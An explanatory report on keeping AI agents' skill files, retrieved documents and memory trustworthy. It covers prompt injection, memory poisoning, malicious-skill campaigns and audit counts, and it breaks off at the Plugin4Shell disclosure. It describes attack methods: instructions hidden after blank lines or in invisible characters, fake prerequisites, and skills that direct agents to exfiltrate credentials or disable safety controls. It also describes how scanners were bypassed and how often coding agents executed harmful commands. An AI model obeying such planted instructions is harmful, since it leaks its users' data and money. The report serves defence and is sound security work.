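# Keeping AI Agents' Skill Files, Retrieved Documents and Memory Trustworthy

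## How stored text steers an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as editing files, sending mail or paying a bill. The ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, stores data, calls the tools and determines which of the model's proposed actions to execute. Nobody retrains the model for each customer or procedure, so much of the information an agent needs about a particular workplace is stored as text outside the model. The runtime supplies that text when it seems relevant to a task.

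The stored text comes from skills, document collections and persistent memory. A skill is a folder with a markdown file of instructions (SKILL.md), often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the runtime fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model with the question. Persistent memory holds notes that an agent saves in one session and uses in later ones. Anyone who can change the text in any of these stores can change what the agent does without changing the model or the runtime.

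### How the runtime assembles a context

Suppose a company gives its purchasing department an assistant of this kind. Someone in finance has installed an invoice skill from a registry, a public site or index that offers skills and plugins. The skill contains instructions for matching an invoice to a purchase order. The assistant can search the company's documents, including a payment policy that requires a second approver for any payment above €10,000. It also has a note of a furniture supplier's bank account, saved during a session last spring. An employee now asks it to pay that supplier's latest invoice.

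The runtime starts with the system instructions, the standing text in which the developer or employer describes the assistant's job and its limits. It adds a short description of each installed skill, then the employee's request. Once the model picks the invoice skill, the runtime loads the whole skill file. A search of the documents adds two or three passages of the payment policy, and a search of memory adds the supplier's account number. The context is all the text the model receives at one step, whatever its source. The model then proposes an action, such as a call to the payment tool. The runtime executes or refuses it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

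*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the memory part of this loop. An agent's action is *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *Q* is the task, *o* is what the agent observes at that step (including the visible history), and *m* is what it has recalled. A retrieval step, *m* = R(*M*, *o*, *Q*), selects whatever seems to fit the task from the whole memory *M* and usually formats it as text snippets. Two other operations change *M*. The first turns tool outputs and other by-products into candidate memories, and the second merges these with older entries, resolves conflicts or discards what has little use.

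A supplier has no access to π, the model's way of choosing actions, and does not set *Q*, but its invoices and emails enter *o*. Anything in *o* may be stored in *M* and retrieved as *m* months later, when the employee has a different task. Hu and colleagues distinguish RAG, in which the agent consults a static body of knowledge, from agent memory, which keeps changing through the agent's own work.

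### Instructions and data in one sequence

The people who built the assistant want it to obey the system instructions, apply the policy as a company rule, and treat the supplier's email with some suspicion. But the model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and predicts the next token. Runtimes usually insert markers to show where the user's turn or a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. However, the markers are part of the same sequence, and the training makes the right response more likely without guaranteeing it.

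Prompt injection exploits this with text from an outside source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiting system that scores CVs to approve it. Security engineers often compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers have largely dealt with SQL injection by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry to the database separately so that the database engine cannot run the entry as a command. This works because a database engine processes commands and data differently. A language model does not, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of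 the same kind.

This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. David C accepts that training and marking can make them succeed less often. The argument implies that designers should still expect some attacks to get through after these measures are in place.

Skills make this problem worse because the agent is supposed to follow them. A developer can mark an email as data and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, but doing the same to a skill would make it useless. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the safeguards changed across three ways of extending a model. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI closed in 2024, limited each plugin to a declared list of operations with typed parameters, and plugins were reviewed before publication. The Model Context Protocol, a November 2024 standard for connecting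 models to outside tools, kept the typed operations but dropped the compulsory review. Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, replaced the typed interface with ordinary prose. Anyone who can describe a procedure can now write a skill, which is much of the format's appeal. Li and colleagues count the missing boundary between data and instructions among the format's most severe weaknesses, and they do not think incremental fixes alone can remove it.

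The payment policy is reference material, but the assistant should also obey its €10,000 rule. Much the same applies to the employee's remembered preferences. Telling the assistant to treat all stored text only as information would stop it from doing its job.

Designers can respond with a label or a gate. A label is a provenance or trust mark shown to the model, such as the word "unverified" beside a remembered account number, and the model may ignore it. A gate is a rule the runtime enforces outside the model, whatever the model proposes. For example, the runtime can refuse every transfer to an account missing from the finance department's own supplier register, however persuasive the text in the context is.

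Many gates apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. David C recommends fixed safeguards of this sort and relays a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly to the purchasing assistant, the rule would forbid any payment while a supplier's invoice was in the context, because suppliers have no right to move the company's money. That is safe but conflicts with the tool's purpose. A workable version would let the assistant prepare the payment but leave its release to an employee or a fixed check.

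Official and industry guidance is similar. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, lists privilege first among agent risks. OWASP (2026), the non-profit software security foundation, published advice from the founder of its list of language-model risks, who recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

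### Integrity, truth and confidentiality

Poisoning means placing false or harmful content in a store so that the agent later uses it. It overlaps with prompt injection, but a false account number in the assistant's memory is poisoning even if it contains no instruction. Prompt injection can also happen without poisoning, as when the assistant processes an email containing a hostile instruction but doesn't save it.

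Poisoning is an attack on integrity, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The definition includes authenticity, meaning that the information is what it purports to be. For an agent's stores, integrity depends on whether anyone has changed or planted the text. NIST's entry for *data integrity* uses a narrower sense, which requires only that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored.

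The difference between these definitions matters for memory. Suppose the assistant copied the furniture supplier's account number from a forged email into a note. The assistant had permission to write the note and nobody has changed it since, so nothing is wrong with it under the narrower definition. Only checking its authenticity, that is, whether the number really came from the supplier, would reveal the problem.

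The usual tools for checking integrity are hashes and signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a text. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so comparing it with an earlier hash shows whether the text was altered. A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign that exact text. Provenance is a record of where a text came from and which earlier material it derives from.

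OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) recommends signatures, hashes and provenance tracking for skills. These work well for skills because each has an identifiable publisher who can sign the finished version. They help less when an assistant has copied a forged account number from an email into a note. A hash would show only that the note had not changed, and a signature would show only that the assistant wrote it. A provenance record linking the number to the email would help, provided that a person or an automated rule used it to check the number before the money was sent.

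Integrity is also separate from truth. The *Data Integrity* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces a note from a 2007 standard for industrial control systems. According to the note, data integrity concerns whether data values stay constant, not what information they represent or how trustworthy their source is. If the company lowered its approval threshold to €5,000 in June and left the old policy in the collection, the old policy would be genuine and unaltered but wrong. Conversely, a vendor might slip an accurate page about its own products into the collection without permission.

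*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. This is separate from whether information is authentic or correct. An agent could include the supplier's genuine, correct account number in an answer to an employee who isn't authorised to see it. Tighter read permissions would prevent that, but they wouldn't stop the agent from giving a forged number to an employee who is authorised.

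### Who can write, who reads, and how long a bad entry lasts

The purchasing assistant's three stores differ in how an outsider might reach them and in how widely a bad entry spreads.

| Store and example | Who can write to it | Whose work it affects | An outsider's way in | How long a bad entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: the invoice procedure | Its author, whoever controls the publishing account, and anyone with edit rights to the installed folder | Every agent with the skill installed, on each task of that kind | Publishing a skill, taking over a publisher's account, or tampering with software the skill depends on | Until someone removes or replaces the skill |
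| Document collection: the payment policy | Staff with edit rights, and any automatic feed of mail, uploads or web pages | Anyone whose question brings up the passage and whose permissions allow it | Sending or publishing a document that the collection takes in | Until someone deletes the document and updates the search index |
| Persistent memory: the supplier's account | The agent itself, and in many products the user | Later sessions of the same user or project, and other users or agents where they share the memory | Supplying anything the agent processes while it is able to save notes | Until the user or the agent corrects or deletes the note, or it expires |

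Public registries have required very little of people who publish skills. According to OWASP, publishing on ClawHub, a large skill registry, once took only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. Li and colleagues point out that a single approval at installation then gives the skill lasting authority. The harm a skill can do depends on where it runs. On Anthropic's programming interface for Claude, it runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. In Claude Code, the company's coding tool, the same skill file can run with all the user's rights on the local machine, although Claude Code now offers isolation as well.

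A document has a narrower effect because the agent sees it only when a search returns it. If only the finance department can edit the payment policy, a stranger has little chance of changing it. But if the same collection also includes supplier correspondence, the stranger may not need to change the policy, because a passage from a letter that contradicts it can appear next to it in the context.

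An outsider can get text into an agent's memory without access to the store, because the agent writes the memory itself. In *Agent memory*, the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now maintains the skill format, asks developers to keep source, memory and instruction separate. A web page is a source, and an agent's note about the page may become a memory. Neither should gain the authority of an approved instruction just because it has been stored. Some products make part of this separation visible. Claude Code, for example, has one kind of file for instructions written by people and another for the agent's own notes.

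An instruction planted only in a conversation stops working when the conversation ends, although any payment already made stands. If the instruction is stored, it returns to the agent's context whenever the runtime loads or retrieves it, so the forger has to succeed only once. The payment may follow weeks later, in a session where the employee sees an ordinary request and an ordinary invoice. Deleting the forged email by then would not remove the stored note.

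OWASP includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its list of the ten main risks for agents, published on 9 December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes memory poisoning as changing an agent's behaviour long after the first interaction, and cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. The list reflects expert concern and is a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, updated in August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first, even though relatively few incidents have been recorded.

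OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a weakness that Cisco's researchers found and demonstrated in Claude Code and named MemoryTrap. If a developer copied a software project and approved a routine installation, hostile content in the project could enter the agent's persistent memory and global configuration. From there it could influence other projects and later sessions, even after the computer restarted. The content was influential partly because Claude Code put user memories in the system prompt, alongside the system instructions. Anthropic removed them from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which closed this route but did not settle how much priority other products give the memories they load.

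The stores can also contaminate one another. OWASP describes malicious skills that write to an agent's memory file, or to the file that defines its identity, so their effects outlast the skill. If the company found that its invoice skill was malicious, someone would have to uninstall it and then check every note the assistant had saved while the skill was active, including the furniture supplier's account.

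## Skill files and what audits of them have found

The purchasing assistant's invoice skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. This file opens with a few lines of metadata that give the skill's name and describe what it does and when to use it. Some publishers also list trigger phrases or request permissions there. The rest of the file is ordinary prose explaining how to match an invoice to a purchase order, what to do when the totals differ and whom to ask about a missing delivery note. The folder may also hold scripts, such as a short Python program that extracts the totals from a PDF, and reference files, such as a list of tax codes.

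Most skills have no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills and found scripts in 11.8% to 15.7% of those from GitHub and the registries Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. The share was 44.1% on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

### What the agent loads, and when

The runtime loads skills in stages, because loading every file at the start would soon fill the context of an agent with hundreds of skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme, known as progressive disclosure. The runtime loads the descriptions first, then a skill's SKILL.md when a task matches, as with the invoice skill. The reference files and scripts stay on disk until the procedure requires them, and the agent can run a script without reading its code.

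Each stage gives a dishonest publisher a different way to influence the agent. The descriptions are in the context of every session, and their wording can bias which skill the model chooses. The full instructions have far more influence once loaded. They can direct the agent to send files to an outside address, leave a step out of its report to the user, or save a note that outlasts the skill. In the invoice skill, one false sentence about where to send payments would be enough to misdirect them. None of this requires malicious code, so a scanner that examines only scripts would miss it.

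A script can do damage without the model's cooperation. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a calculator skill with an innocent description whose script opens a connection that lets an attacker control the user's computer. Reference files are easier to overlook. A reviewer who stops at the end of SKILL.md never sees them, but the agent may follow them as part of the procedure. A skill can also fetch text or code from the internet while it runs, and the publisher can change that material after a review.

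Users approve a skill once, as a whole, and rarely see any of this. In their January survey, Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approved and what the skill does. In December 2025, the security research team Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a GIF-making skill that silently downloaded and ran ransomware.

### From Claude Code to a shared format

The format came out of work on Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), Claude Code handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Within weeks of the October 2025 launch, developers had put thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for other coding agents, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December and gave it to the Agentic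 AI Foundation in October 2026.

By then more than 70 agent platforms supported skills, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. People had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Because the same skill folder works in agents from competing companies, one malicious skill can reach the users of all of them. When Anthropic handed the standard over, security guidance for people who write and install skills was still on the proposed roadmap.

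### Vulnerable skills

Published estimates of the share of "bad" skills range from less than 1% to nearly half. Much of this variation arises because audits count different things. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not its author intended any. A flagged skill is one that a scanner has marked as suspicious, correctly or not. A malicious skill is one whose author intended harm, and showing that intent takes more evidence than a suspicious line of code.

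The first large survey, by Liu and colleagues, looked for vulnerabilities in skills. In December 2025 they downloaded 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that list skills from public repositories without requiring a security review. After they removed duplicates, dead links, near-empty files and skills not in English, 31,132 remained. Their scanner used fixed rules to check code and language-model classifiers to check text. It looked for 14 patterns in four groups: prompt injection, data exfiltration (sending data to outsiders), privilege escalation (gaining more access than the task needs) and supply-chain risks such as code from unreliable sources.

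The audit found at least one pattern of weakness in 26.1% of the skills. Data exfiltration appeared in 13.3% and privilege escalation in 11.8%. Skills with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of a weakness as skills with only instructions.

The researchers tested the scanner against labels that people had assigned by hand. Of the skills it marked as vulnerable, 86.7% were vulnerable (its precision), and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable skills (its recall). If the same rates held across the whole collection, about 7,000 of the 8,126 marked skills would be vulnerable and the scanner would have missed another 1,500. The false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, so the true share would be about 27%.

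The more serious problem with the 26.1% figure is that Liu and colleagues count deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, such as overly broad file access, all as "vulnerabilities", because their scanner can't reliably tell them apart. A skill that installs a software library without specifying an exact version counts as vulnerable. So do many legitimate tools for security testing, a category in which 67.4% of skills were counted as vulnerable. The figure may also miss some malware, since 7,353 skills had disappeared from their repositories before the researchers could analyse them, and some may have been removed because someone had recognised them as malicious.

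The survey also found that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns, such as hidden instructions or disguised code, which the authors believed strongly suggest malicious intent. Their follow-up study gives reason to doubt that inference.

### Malicious skills

For the follow-up, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 to find out which ones did harm. They first narrowed the collection to 4,287 candidates, using pattern rules and a language model that assessed the prose. They then ran each candidate several times in an isolated container, planted fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. Of these candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously, for example by sending the bait to an outside server or contacting an undocumented domain. Two researchers independently examined the code and logs of all 762,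 compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16% of the collection, compared with 5.2% in the earlier study's high-severity class. However, the two studies used different snapshots and very different standards of proof.

The count of 157 is a lower bound. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern in the first pass were never run and are classed only as likely benign. The containers ran Linux and stopped each execution after 60 seconds, so a skill that attacks only Windows or macOS, or that waits longer than that to act, could have gone undetected. The study did not cover private repositories or skills that companies share internally.

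One attacker, who mass-produced imitations of well-known brands from a template, was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 confirmed cases. A single busy publisher can therefore change the overall rate substantially within weeks. The malicious skills tended either to steal credentials by running external code or to subvert the agent through instructions in the documentation. Skills that did one were less likely than chance to do the other. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

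### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are rare enough that even a fairly good scanner will be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. If a share *p* of skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a fraction *d* of those while raising false alarms on a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a hypothetical scanner detected 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, it would catch about 141 of the 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 in the follow-up study. It would also flag about 9,822 of the other 98,223, so only about 1.4% of its nearly 10,000 alarms would be correct.

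Detecting more of the malicious skills would hardly help, because almost all the alarms come from harmless ones. Even a scanner that caught all 157 would be right in under 2% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct when the scanner catches 90% of malicious skills, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.14%. The result also depends on how far 157 falls short of the true number of malicious skills. If there were ten times as many, the original scanner would be right in about 13% of its alarms, still too few to justify removing a skill without further checks.

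Actual results have been similar. Liu and colleagues report that the best method using static analysis alone, which examines files without running them, had a precision of at most 1.1% on their data. *MalSkills* (2026) reports much better results for a detector that combines a language model with formal reasoning about a skill's behaviour. The detector raised 620 alarms on a collection named Wild-Skills-150K, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. If the collection holds about 150,000 skills, as its name suggests, the 220 wrong alarms amount to a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%. The review covered only flagged skills, so it can't show how many malicious ones the detector missed.

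### What registry scanners flag

Registries display scanner verdicts beside the skills they list. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub uses the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and its own language-model detector, Skills.sh uses several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory uses more than 50 fixed rules. Part of the difference may reflect real differences in risk, since ClawHub has more scripts and a worse history of malware. But the registries list many of the same skills, so much of the eightfold gap probably comes from where each tool sets its threshold. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues found that scanners disagreed even within one registry, in a set of 67,453 ClawHub skill versions.

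Scanners usually examine a skill without the project around it. A skill that reads cloud credentials and uploads files seems alarming in isolation, but is normal in a deployment tool's repository, where the code and documentation explain why it needs both. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took high-risk alerts for which a GitHub repository was available and checked whether the skill fitted the project. They also considered the project's age, activity, size and popularity. Of 2,887 flagged skill-repository pairs, only 15 remained suspicious.

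Those 15 are the 0.52% in the paper's abstract. That figure is a share of the 2,887 pairs, all of which a scanner had already flagged, and not of all skills. The same skill can appear in several pairs, and the pairs leave out the many skills that no scanner flagged.

The paper offers its context score for sorting alerts, and relying on it for more would be unwise. A patient attacker can build a plausible project around a malicious skill, or add one to an established project after taking over its account. The paper also reports skills in abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over, and such a skill might well pass a check of the project's history. ClawHub hosts its skills itself, so a skill there may have no GitHub repository to compare it with.

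### Other counts

Several security companies and research groups have made their own counts. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) surveyed ClawHub and Skills.sh. The largest count, by the antivirus company ESET, covered the first half of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

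| Count | Skills examined | Wider category | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, follow-up | 98,380 | 4,287 candidates | 157, after running them and manual review |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical security issue | 76 payloads, after manual review |
| *MalSkills* | Wild-Skills-150K, from seven registries | 620 flagged | 400, after manual review |
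| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | About 25,000 suspicious | More than 3,000 |

ESET's figures amount to one malicious skill in 300, about twice the rate of the follow-up study. The two rates are compatible because the confirmed 157 are a lower bound. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) explains why the 76 cases are not a rate either. The reviewers inflated the number by counting a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name, but they also undercounted because they didn't have time to examine everything their detectors had flagged.

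All these studies count published skills, but the risk to users depends on which skills they install, and installations are unlikely to be spread evenly over a million skills. Hundreds of malicious skills that nobody downloads are less dangerous than one that thousands of people use.

### ClawHavoc and later campaigns

In early 2026 attackers flooded ClawHub with malware. Security researchers named the campaign ClawHavoc (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*). On 2 February, while the campaign was under way, VirusTotal (2026) reported that one ClawHub user had published 314 skills, all of which its analysis classed as malicious. These skills offered cryptocurrency analysis, finance tracking, social media statistics and automatic updates.

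The skills worked in much the same way, with set-up instructions that told the user to download and run a program from elsewhere. That program was the malware, such as a Trojan or data stealer. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* explains that the skill itself often looked clean because it didn't contain the malware. A scan of the folder would find only a description, some plausible instructions and a link.

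Most of the malicious skills that researchers have collected use this trick. The benchmark *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them (86.3%) made an ordinary-looking task depend on a fake prerequisite. The malware then mainly stole credentials and data, behaviour already familiar from malicious software packages. *MalSkillBench* concludes that such collections reflect a few large campaigns, and it adds generated examples to cover other kinds of attack. A scanner that scores well on real ClawHub samples may therefore simply be good at recognising fake prerequisites.

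*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a more varied set of 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story. Of those 82, 34 were malicious installers, and the other common type stole credentials. Smaller groups intercepted everything the user wrote to the agent, switched off the agent's safety controls, or registered the agent with a server from which the attacker could send commands.

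The attacks continued after registries introduced scanning. In November 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported findings from the security company Acronis, though earlier counts may have included some of these skills. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) describes a campaign that began in July and offered altered copies of popular skills. One copy was still on Skills.sh after passing three security scans. Imitating a popular skill may also help an attacker get people to install it.

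### Malicious skills without malicious code

ClawHavoc used the skill as bait for conventional malware. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) summarises the company's analysis, as of October 2026, of 35,878 skills it had received. VirusTotal classed 6,637 as malicious, and 62% of these contained no malicious code. Instead, their documentation gave the agent harmful plain-language instructions to carry out with its own tools.

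The 6,637 skills classified as malicious were 18.5% of those submitted to the malware scanner. That percentage can't be used to estimate their share in registries, because people have a reason to submit files they distrust. The classification was also automated, and some of the skills were researchers' demonstrations with harmless payloads. The more informative finding is that 62% of the malicious skills, roughly 4,100, contained no harmful code. This helps explain why conventional antivirus tools, which look for such code, do badly at detecting them.

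In most of the 6,637 skills, anyone who opened the file could see the harmful instruction, though its wording might make it seem routine. VirusTotal found deliberate hiding in only 90. In 56 of them the instruction came after a long run of blank lines, in 28 it was in a comment that web pages don't display, and in six it used invisible characters. In each case, a reviewer looking at the page would not see the same text as an agent reading the raw file. These too are minimum counts, because the analysts included a skill only if the hidden text was the instruction their pipeline had flagged.

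The usual advice to read a skill before installing it is more useful than it seems from the cases where the instruction was hidden. Reading would reveal the instruction in nearly all of VirusTotal's malicious sample, but the reader would also have to recognise it as harmful, which can be difficult. A request to send configuration data to a "validation" service can look like normal set-up to someone who has never seen the legitimate version.

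### What agents do with a harmful skill

An agent could in principle protect its user by refusing to run harmful commands. Yang and colleagues tested this with two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They chose these agents because both were available throughout Transurban, the toll-road company that took part in the study. They started with 471 harmful shell commands from real sources. Six language models each wrote a harmless-looking skill around every command, giving 2,826 skills. The researchers gave the skills to both agents in a controlled environment and obtained 5,629 completed runs.

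A run counted as exploited if the agent was induced to call the harmful command. This happened in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and in 71.6% to 74.0% with Qwen Code. Each range covers the results of two scoring methods, a majority vote of three language-model judges and the same vote corrected for runs in which the agent had said it would execute the command. The rates were almost the same whichever of the six models had written the skill.

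The judges are a weak point because they agreed with each other moderately on the Gemini runs but no better than chance on the Qwen runs. Relying on a single judge could have put Qwen's rate off by more than 20 percentage points. However, the final labels agreed well with those of people who hadn't seen the judges' verdicts (Cohen's κ = 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the gap between the two agents is too large for the choice of scoring method to explain.

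These percentages apply once a malicious skill is installed and the agent is using it. An ordinary user's chance of suffering an attack also depends on how often people install such skills. The tests used synthetic skills and covered only two of the 70 or so platforms that support the format. Other agents, or later versions of these two, may refuse more often.

The agent explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had more often overlooked the harmful step, or mentioned it but never committed to running it, so the attack might have succeeded in a slightly different task. The type of command also mattered, at least for Qwen Code, which followed only 38.5% of the skills that sent data to an outsider. Gemini CLI followed 95.5% of them.

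In about a tenth of Qwen's non-exploited runs, the agent declined the harmful step because it had nothing to do with the task. Gemini CLI never did this. The defence is modest, but the agent only has to judge whether the user's request calls for a command, not whether the command is dangerous. An invoice skill that required the company's cloud passwords would fail that check, however harmlessly the requirement was worded.

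## Checking, pinning and confining skill files

Since agents rarely refuse a harmful step, most of the protection must come from the people and software that handle a skill before and during its use. The invoice skill's publisher uploads it, a registry scans and lists it, someone in finance installs it, and the purchasing assistant's runtime loads it when an invoice arrives. When the publisher releases an update, these steps start again. Each step has its own control, and it is easy to overestimate what any one control establishes.

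### Review and scanning

A clean scan means that the scanner's rules or language model found nothing to report in the files they examined. Scanners make ordinary errors, and an attacker can also design a skill to get past them. *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, a 2026 article from the software security company Mend.io, reports that the consultancy Trail of Bits bypassed every skill scanner it tested. One scanner cut off an unusually long file before the harmful part. Compiled code and Word documents went unexamined. A language model acting as judge accepted a malicious change because the skill presented it as company network configuration, and flagged legitimate code because of its comments. Three of the four malicious test skills took less than an hour to build.

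Those tests show what a capable attacker can do, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) cites success rates from a test by Qu and colleagues, who hid attacks in the code examples of skill documentation. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the attacks got through strong defences, and 2.5% evaded both static analysis and the model's safety training.

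A skill rejected by one registry can also still be published on another. According to Mend.io, attackers publish where scanning is light and then use the installation count as a recommendation on other sites. On one marketplace they distributed a malicious scanner as a skill. Mend.io prefers to put the check in a company's own code repository, where version control and approval rules already exist. It sells tools for this, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them, because a single internal policy can cover skills from every registry. OWASP likewise recommends that businesses keep an internal mirror or list of approved skills. This takes staff time, since someone has to read each skill and know the task well enough to notice a step that doesn't belong.

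### Publisher identity and signatures

A valid signature doesn't show who holds the key or whether they are honest. A skill's name, author and description are just text the publisher typed. ClawHub listed skills with names such as "Google Calendar Integration" that had no connection to the brand they named, and OWASP found that the registry made no trademark check at publication. A signature becomes useful when a registry has verified who owns the key and can revoke it. Even then, a dishonest publisher can validly sign a malicious skill, and an attacker who steals the key can sign a malicious update.

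The signature check works only if the signature covers the whole skill folder and the key comes from somewhere the attacker can't edit. OWASP's sample code verifies a single file, so if a client applied it only to SKILL.md, an altered script or reference file would pass. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a proposed manifest for skills on any platform, puts the publisher's public key, the content hash and the signature in the same file. Someone who rewrote the skill could replace all three with a new, consistent set, so the client must compare the key with one it already trusts.

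OWASP also recommends transparency logs, which record every publication, update and deletion in a registry. A log can't stop a bad release, but it lets publishers notice versions they never made. An attacker may also try to force a client back to an old release with a known flaw, and a client that checks only signatures would accept it because the old signature is still valid.

### Hashes, pins and what they leave out

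Pinning fixes an installation to one reviewed version, identified by a hash. The client computes the hash of the files it receives and refuses to install them unless it matches the one the reviewer recorded. A match shows only that the files are the ones that were reviewed, so any malicious instruction the reviewer missed will still be installed.

The hash also covers only the skill's own files. A skill may install a software library, call a remote service or tell the agent to follow instructions on a website. OWASP advises pinning nested libraries by hash too, since a harmless-looking skill can have a malicious dependency. No comparable mechanism covers a web page, which its owner can edit at any time.

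The security company AIR demonstrated this gap in June 2026. As Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR built a skill that contained no malicious code but pointed agents to an outside address that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR listed the skill on a popular marketplace, promoted it with an Instagram ad and changed the linked content after the scans. The altered content did no damage and collected only users' email addresses.

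By AIR's own count, it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR's later report, *Plugin4Shell*, says the company "seized control" of these agents, but that wording is too strong for collecting email addresses. The exact number doesn't affect what the demonstration shows. A pinned copy of the skill would have passed every hash check, because the skill's own files never had to change.

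Version 1.0 of OWASP's list of skill risks, published on 17 August 2026, treats external instructions as a separate class of risk. Mend.io's article describes this as the only problem on the list that ordinary software security hasn't solved: "There is no lockfile for prose." (A lockfile records the exact version and hash of each library a program uses.) The article recommends either copying the linked text into the package before review, or restricting which sites a skill may consult and recording a hash of the text at every load. But a copied page of tax rates would soon be out of date, and a recorded hash helps only if someone examines the page when the hash changes. For a skill that prepares payments, a company could reasonably forbid linked instructions altogether.

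### Skills that turn harmful later

More often, the skill itself changes. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs had found on Skills.sh. Attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until many people had installed them. Then they added instructions to steal passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes the attackers were reserving for later.

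One family of the cloned skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though this is not a count of people and may include many installations from the harmless period. Zenity could not say how many users lost data. The case shows that a long installation history is poor evidence that the next version is safe. Pinning the early version would have kept the later instructions out.

An attacker can also gain control of a trusted skill by taking over the abandoned repository that its registry listing points to. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven such repositories, affecting 121 skills. AIR has reported that 925 skills used by 134,000 agents were hijacked through their repositories. The counts come from different searches and can't be compared directly. In both cases, the skill keeps its name, listing and installation history when someone else takes control.

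### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is the standard protection against a takeover, but it works only if the client checks the files it receives against the pin. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in which four major coding agents skipped that check: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

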